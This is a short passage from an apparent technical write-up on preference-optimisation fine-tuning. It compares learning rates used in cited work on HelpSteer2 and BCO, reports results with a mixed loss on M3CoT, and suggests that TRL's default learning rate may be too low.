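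The learning rate also needs tuning for every method. Jung and colleagues used 2 × 10⁻⁷ for their HelpSteer2 win rates and 5 × 10⁻⁷ elsewhere, and Wang and colleagues trained BCO at 5 × 10⁻⁶. With the mixed loss, 5 × 10⁻⁶ worked best on M3CoT, while 5 × 10⁻⁷ gave only a moderate improvement and 5 × 10⁻⁵ sharply reduced accuracy. TRL's default of 5 × 10⁻⁷ may therefore be ten times too low for some models and data.
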